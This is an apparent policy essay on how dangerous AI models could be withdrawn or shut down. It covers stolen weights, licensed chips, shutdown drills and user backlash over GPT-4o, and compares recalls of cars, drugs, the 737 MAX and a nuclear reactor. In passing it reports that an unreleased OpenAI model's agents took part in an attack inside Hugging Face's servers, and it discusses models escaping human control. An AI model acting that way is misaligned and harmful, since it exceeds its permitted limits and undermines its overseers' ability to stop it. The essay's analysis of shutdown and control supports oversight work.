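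A thief who has stolen a model's weights has no reason to obey a shutdown order and may be impossible to identify. Police or intelligence agencies might find the servers, and a cloud company could then close the thief's account. Even that would probably fail if a foreign government had taken the weights. The developer should still keep its own copy, because it would need the model to work out what the thief could do with it and to prepare defences.

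### Systems that hospitals and banks depend on

A developer can easily switch off a model that runs inside a hospital, but it may be afraid to, because stopping could cause immediate and certain harm, while the harm from continuing is only a risk. Anthropic has partnered with the IT company DXC to build Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on, according to a notice beneath Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

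Customers may not know they depend on a model. After the June order, requests to Fable 5 also failed at Netlify, a web hosting company that passed its own customers' requests to Anthropic, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to identify every direct or indirect connection to such a model and check whether their suppliers might keep sending requests to it.

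The customer can do the most about this, by arranging a backup before anything goes wrong. Nadella's principles include never relying on a single model for an important outcome. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider measures short of a full stop, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability, or moving customers to an earlier version. Anthropic took the last of these measures when it pointed customers to Opus 4.8, but it wouldn't work if the older model had the same fault.

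ControlAI has proposed regular drills, such as turning off all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't take part. A five-minute drill would expose software that crashes as soon as it loses access to its model. It would reveal much less about a hospital that could cope without AI for five minutes but would run short of staff after a day. A day-long drill would be more informative, but it could hurt patients.

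### Chips that need a licence to run

Governments could enforce a shutdown themselves if AI chips worked only with a valid operating licence. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed such chips in 2024, according to Axios. In one version, each chip would hold a digital licence that expires after a fixed time. If a company refused a shutdown order, officials would not renew its licences. This could also work against someone running stolen or published weights, if they used licensed chips.

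Shorter licences let officials shut chips down sooner. If licences last 30 days and expire at different times, the average chip will keep running for 15 days after officials stop renewing them, which is far too slow for an emergency. With one-day licences, the average falls to 12 hours, but if the licensing system failed for a day, every chip that depended on it would stop.

Governments could abuse this licensing system. Some people already suspect that the June order was partly meant to punish Anthropic, and a government that controlled the licences could cut off a company without its cooperation. Requiring a court or a second agency to approve each refusal would reduce this risk, but would also slow down a justified shutdown. Refusing a chip's licence also stops harmless work on that chip along with the dangerous model.

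Security is another problem, because an attacker who stole the keys used to sign licences could turn off chips across a country or issue licences to anyone. Versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

It also says that countries with access to the technology would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge AI chips include the mechanism. If China made chips without it, developers who wanted to avoid American control would have a reason to buy them. Most chips already in data centres would be unaffected, so the mechanism would become useful only as companies replaced them. Licensed chips might eventually help against a defiant company in a country that required them, but they are poorly suited to stopping a dangerous model in the next year or two.

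### Why people turn systems back on

A shutdown has to survive pressure for as long as the danger lasts. Suppose there is a 10% chance each week that the people in charge give in and restore a model. The chance that it is still off after n weeks is:

0.9^n

That comes to 35% after ten weeks and about 6% after six months. The weekly figure is invented, and the real one would change as customers found alternatives or new evidence appeared.

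A company loses money every day its system is offline, so the pressure to turn it back on starts on the first day. Anthropic apologised to its customers on the evening it withdrew Fable 5 and said it was already working to restore access. The danger also gets harder to see, because a model that isn't running can't hurt anyone, and managers can easily mistake weeks without harm for evidence that the model was safe all along.

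A model is much easier to keep off if nobody outside the company uses it. OpenAI has deactivated the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026). That model had no customers who would need a replacement or campaign to get it back.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but reversed the decision within 24 hours because paying customers asked for the model back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these customers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

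Users' posts suggest that attachment mattered at least as much as practical need. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model and 13% expressed practical dependence on it. Both figures include the 6% that expressed both. One user called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compared reactions in Japanese and English, a Japanese user described the model as a friend and wrote, "I cried all morning." Campaigners are more attached than most users, so these figures don't measure how common such feelings were among all users.

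OpenAI tried again in 2026, announcing on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Users planned street protests at its headquarters (PiunikaWeb, 2026), and some built their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This time OpenAI went ahead. By then only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day, and the company had made its newer models friendlier. It also kept GPT-4o available to developers through its API, so the model was still running.

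This case is only indirect evidence about dangerous systems, because OpenAI was retiring an old product. Users might accept a withdrawal more readily if the company showed them evidence that the model was hurting people. They might also refuse to believe it, especially if the model's replies to them had always been kind.

Some of the anger was about how OpenAI handled the change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which classified roughly 57,000 posts from the campaign, found complaints about short notice, the pace of the retirement and whether the replacements were ready. A company can fix those problems when it plans to retire an old model. In an emergency it can't give two weeks' notice or wait for most users to move on, so it should expect a reaction closer to that of August 2025.

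## Who withdraws dangerous products in other industries

AI companies have withdrawn too few dangerous systems to show who usually acts first, but other industries have decades of records. Makers start most car recalls and about half of drug removals in the US. Regulators have more influence than those figures show, because makers often act under threat of regulatory action. Outsiders such as doctors, customers and foreign governments often warn of the danger but seldom make the final decision.

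### Cars

In the US, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it, tell owners and fix it for free. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calls a recall "influenced" if it followed one of the agency's investigations and "uninfluenced" if the carmaker acted without the agency's involvement, according to the law firm Sidley in *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*.

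Makers started 874 (88%) of the 997 recalls in 2025 without the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). But the other 123 recalls covered slightly more than half of all the recalled items, which include vehicles, tyres, child seats and other equipment.

| Year | Recalls | Influenced by NHTSA | Share of recalled items in influenced recalls |
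|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 780 | 37% | 44% |
| 2015 | 970 | 11% | 72% |
| 2022 | 1,050 | 3% | 10% |
| 2025 | 997 | 12% | 50% |
| All years, 2005–2025 | 16,931 | 14% | 44% |

Recalls influenced by NHTSA in 2025 covered about 128,000 items on average, compared with about 18,000 for other recalls. Makers may be more reluctant to start a recall when it will be expensive, as the firm's decision rule predicts. Popular cars may also generate more complaints, which would make NHTSA more likely to investigate them.

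NHTSA labels recalls "influenced" or "uninfluenced", but neither label shows who caused a recall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recall would cost a carmaker $100 million. If the company refuses, NHTSA has an 80% chance of winning in court, and the company would then pay for the recall plus $50 million in penalties. Refusing would cost $120 million on average, so the company recalls the cars "voluntarily". NHTSA caused that recall without ordering it, but would count it as uninfluenced if the company acted before an investigation opened. NHTSA can also count a recall as influenced when the company was already planning it before the investigation began.

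NHTSA very rarely orders a recall. Its guide for car owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, explains that investigators must first convince a panel of the agency's experts, then send the maker a letter requesting a recall. If the maker refuses and NHTSA issues an order, the maker can challenge it in court, where the agency has to prove its case. Most companies agree to a recall long before that. None of the 123 recalls that NHTSA influenced in 2025 involved an order, according to Sidley.

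On 29 April 2026, NHTSA issued its first recall order in decades, for Chinese air bag inflators that had exploded in crashes and killed drivers. It had been receiving reports of deaths and injuries since 2023 and opened a formal investigation in October 2025, just over six months before the order.

Sources differ on who usually notices a defect first. NHTSA says manufacturers often find defects through their own tests and inspections, while the car website Edmunds traces almost all recalls to consumer complaints. Both could be partly right, since many of those complaints go to the manufacturer. A carmaker can therefore start a recall without being the first to know about the danger.

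Car recalls are also weak evidence about whether a company would stop selling a dangerous product. They mainly show that companies will often pay to fix a product, because a recall usually means a free repair and most owners keep driving until they get one. That is more like an AI company fixing a filter than withdrawing a model.

### Medicines

Withdrawing a drug is much more like withdrawing a model. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records, textbooks and medical journals for prescription drugs withdrawn over suspected harm between 1950 and 2014. The median delay between the first published report of harm and the first withdrawal in any country was six years overall and three years for drugs launched after 1960.

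Some of that delay was reasonable. The first report might describe a single patient whose illness had another cause, and a regulator that acted on every such report would remove many good drugs. The study included only withdrawn drugs, so it can't show how many early warnings were false or how many dangerous drugs stayed on sale.

Even deaths did not always lead to quick withdrawal. An earlier study of drugs withdrawn over deaths, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), found that 38% of those launched after 1950 came off the market within a year of the first reported death, but 47% took more than two years. Doctors supplied 76% of the published reports of deaths, so people outside the company and the regulator often raised the alarm.

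Drugs withdrawn in one country often remained available to patients in others. Of the 462 drugs in the larger study, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 in just one country.

Onakpoya and colleagues counted withdrawals by companies and regulators together, so their main results don't show who acted. Bindel and Seifert (2026) found in *US postmarketed drug removals* that manufacturers had removed 88 drugs from the US market since 1955 and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had removed 78. The 88 include drugs that companies dropped because they were obsolete or unprofitable. If, for illustration, half of the 88 were purely commercial decisions, manufacturers would account for only 36% of the safety removals.

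Sources can also wrongly credit a regulator with a company's decision. Bindel and Seifert count the painkiller Vioxx as banned by the FDA, although its maker withdrew it. Companies' explanations can be unreliable too. Onakpoya and colleagues note that when European regulators removed the antidepressant nefazodone because it damaged patients' livers, its manufacturer said it had withdrawn the drug for commercial reasons.

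Pressure from outsiders can also force a safe drug off the market. In 1983, the manufacturer of doxylamine, which many women took for nausea in pregnancy, stopped selling it because of lawsuits alleging that it caused birth defects. Research later disproved the link, but the drug didn't return to the US market for this use until 2013, according to Bindel and Seifert. Fable 5 was offline for only 18 days, so if taking it offline was a mistake, it was a much smaller one.

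### Merck and Vioxx

Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx is the best evidence here that a company will give up a major product without being ordered to. On 30 September 2004, Merck withdrew the drug worldwide after a trial found that long-term users had more heart attacks and strokes. FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) states that Merck decided "independent of input from FDA".

Vioxx had $2.5 billion in sales the year before Merck withdrew it, and Merck's shares fell 27% on the day of the announcement, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company could probably have kept selling the drug with a new warning label. No AI company has yet voluntarily withdrawn a product at a comparable financial loss.

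Merck had evidence of the danger more than four years before it withdrew Vioxx. In June 2000, the FDA received a study in which patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, another painkiller. One explanation was that naproxen protected the heart, which would make even a harmless drug look dangerous by comparison. The FDA did not add the findings to the drug's label until April 2002.

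*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), a study published soon after the withdrawal, combined the results of 18 trials to test that explanation. By the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx had about 2.3 times the heart attack risk of patients on a placebo or another painkiller. Naproxen appeared to cut the risk by only about 14%, which would make a harmless drug look about 1.16 times as risky:

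1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16

So naproxen could explain only a small part of the difference. The 2.3 was uncertain because it was based on 52 heart attacks, and the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.2 to 4.3. Still, the study concluded that Vioxx "should have been withdrawn several years earlier", and faulted both Merck and the regulators for not tracking the evidence as it accumulated.

Some of that evidence was in unpublished Merck trials, which Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and his colleagues obtained through lawsuits against the company and later analysed. They concluded that the risk would have been apparent in 2001, according to MDedge, which also reports Merck's reply that the researchers had used "flawed methods". The researchers had an interest in the outcome, since all of them had worked as consultants for people suing Merck, HealthDay reports. But the 2004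 study reached a similar conclusion through a different analysis.

The delay probably harmed many people. *Educating Health Professionals about Drug and Device Promotion* cites an estimate that Vioxx caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* gives a worldwide figure of 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events, which is probably too high because it applies the extra risk from the final trial to all 80 million users. Many of them must have taken the drug only briefly, and the trial found no extra risk in the first 18 months.

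Merck withdrew Vioxx voluntarily, but it was also under pressure. It had reason to expect lawsuits, and in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion, nearly two years of Vioxx sales, to settle most of the US claims. An independent board was monitoring the trial that led to the withdrawal, so Merck could not easily have kept the results to itself. An AI developer that tests its own model usually has no such board.

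A drug can stay on the market even longer than Vioxx did after a serious safety warning. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, studied 22 drugs withdrawn from the Canadian market and found that 11 had first received such a warning. The median time from warning to withdrawal was 329 days. Vioxx took 895 days, and the weight-loss drug sibutramine took more than eight years.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

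Regulators can be slow too, even the one that knows a product best. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, relying on Boeing's own employees for much of the work. A new 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, faulty sensor data caused flight-control software to push the nose down.

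| March 2019 | Who stopped flights | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ethiopian Airlines | Joined the investigation |
| 11 | China and Indonesia | Told other countries that the plane was airworthy |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union | Said it had no basis for grounding the plane |
| 13 | Canada, then the United States | Grounded the plane |

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured President Trump by phone that the aircraft was safe, and the company recommended a grounding only on the day the FAA imposed one. The FAA said it had been waiting for data, and that new satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site had linked the two accidents. Waiting for data was defensible, since a regulator that grounds planes on a hunch will sometimes be wrong, but China and the European Union acted correctly on less evidence.

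China may have had political reasons to act quickly, because it was in a trade dispute with the US at the time. But Singapore and Britain also acted before the FAA, and they had no such dispute.

The longer delay came before the second crash. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a software fix, the planes could have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's roughly 45-year lifetime, or one every three years. It had already told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months later. The FAA had full authority to act but misjudged how urgent the problem was.

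The regulator closest to the maker is not always the last to act. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Alaska grounded its own MAX 9s that night, and the FAA grounded similar planes the next day, although nobody had died. In both 2019 and 2024, the airline that had just had the accident was the first to stop flying the planes. Airlines are in the same position as deployers of AI.

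The US oversees the leading American AI developers, so the 737 MAX case suggests that other countries might act against a dangerous model first. Italy did so with ChatGPT in 2023. But the US acted first in June 2026, when it issued the order against Fable 5.

### Rancho Seco

Activists have rarely closed a working nuclear reactor, but they came close to doing so on their own at Rancho Seco, near Sacramento, California. The reactor, similar in design to the one that partly melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979, was out of service for more than two years after a serious malfunction in December 1985. Activists collected enough signatures to put its closure to a public vote. Voters narrowly chose to keep it open in June 1988, but in June 1989 about 53% voted to close it, and the utility shut it down the next day. The federal nuclear regulator had allowed the reactor to restart and had not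 asked for it to close.

Cost helped the campaigners a great deal. Rancho Seco had produced only about 40% of the electricity it could have over its lifetime, and customers' bills had risen steeply. The politics were also unusual because the local public owned the utility and elected its board, so voters had authority over the reactor that they don't have over a private company.

Other reactors help to separate these causes:

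- Davis-Besse in Ohio had a similar design and its own serious malfunction in 1985. A private company owned it, local people had no vote on closing it, and it is still running.
- Trojan in Oregon survived three statewide votes. Its owner announced in January 1993, two months after the last one, that it would close the reactor for good because of faulty steam generators.
- Maine Yankee also survived three votes, and its owners closed it in 1997 because it had become too expensive to repair and run.

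Cost alone might have closed Rancho Seco eventually, as it did Trojan and Maine Yankee, but Davis-Besse was also troubled and stayed open for decades. The campaigners probably brought the closure forward by some years, and may have caused it. They would have found it much harder to close a cheap, reliable reactor.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers have some of the same reasons to delay withdrawing a product as Merck and Boeing did. They hold much of the evidence privately, and they earn the profits while other people suffer much of the harm. But Vioxx mostly hurt the patients taking it, so bad publicity could directly reduce sales. That is less likely with a model that harms people who don't use it. AI developers may therefore be less likely to withdraw a product voluntarily than car and drug makers have been.

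The law also explains part of those records. US carmakers must recall cars with safety defects, but most frontier developers have no equivalent duty to fix or withdraw a dangerous model. So the fact that carmakers start 88% of car recalls doesn't show that AI developers would act as often.

Drugs, airliners and reactors need official approval before anyone can sell or run them, so a regulator can withdraw its permission. California had this power over Cruise's driverless cars, but most countries don't require a licence to release a frontier model. American cars are a closer match for AI because their makers certify them without government approval. But carmakers have to meet federal safety standards and drug companies have to run controlled trials, while AI has no settled tests of this kind. Merck and the FDA argued for years over heart attacks that researchers had counted in randomised trials,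 so a developer could probably argue for longer about whether a model is likely to escape human control.

The FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX after the second crash, about as long as OpenAI's agents spent inside Hugging Face's servers. A drug regulator's usual pace would be far too slow to stop agents like those. But a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, while carmakers have to persuade millions of owners to visit a garage. In the average 2024 recall, only 73% of the vehicles had been repaired, according to NHTSA.

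Published weights remove that advantage. The closest parallel is the air bag inflators that NHTSA ordered off the market in April 2026. Importers had apparently brought them in illegally, nobody had a list of the cars that contained them, and the Chinese manufacturer denied that its products were in American cars. NHTSA conceded that "a traditional recall is unlikely". Model weights are harder to withdraw in one respect, because anyone can copy them for free.
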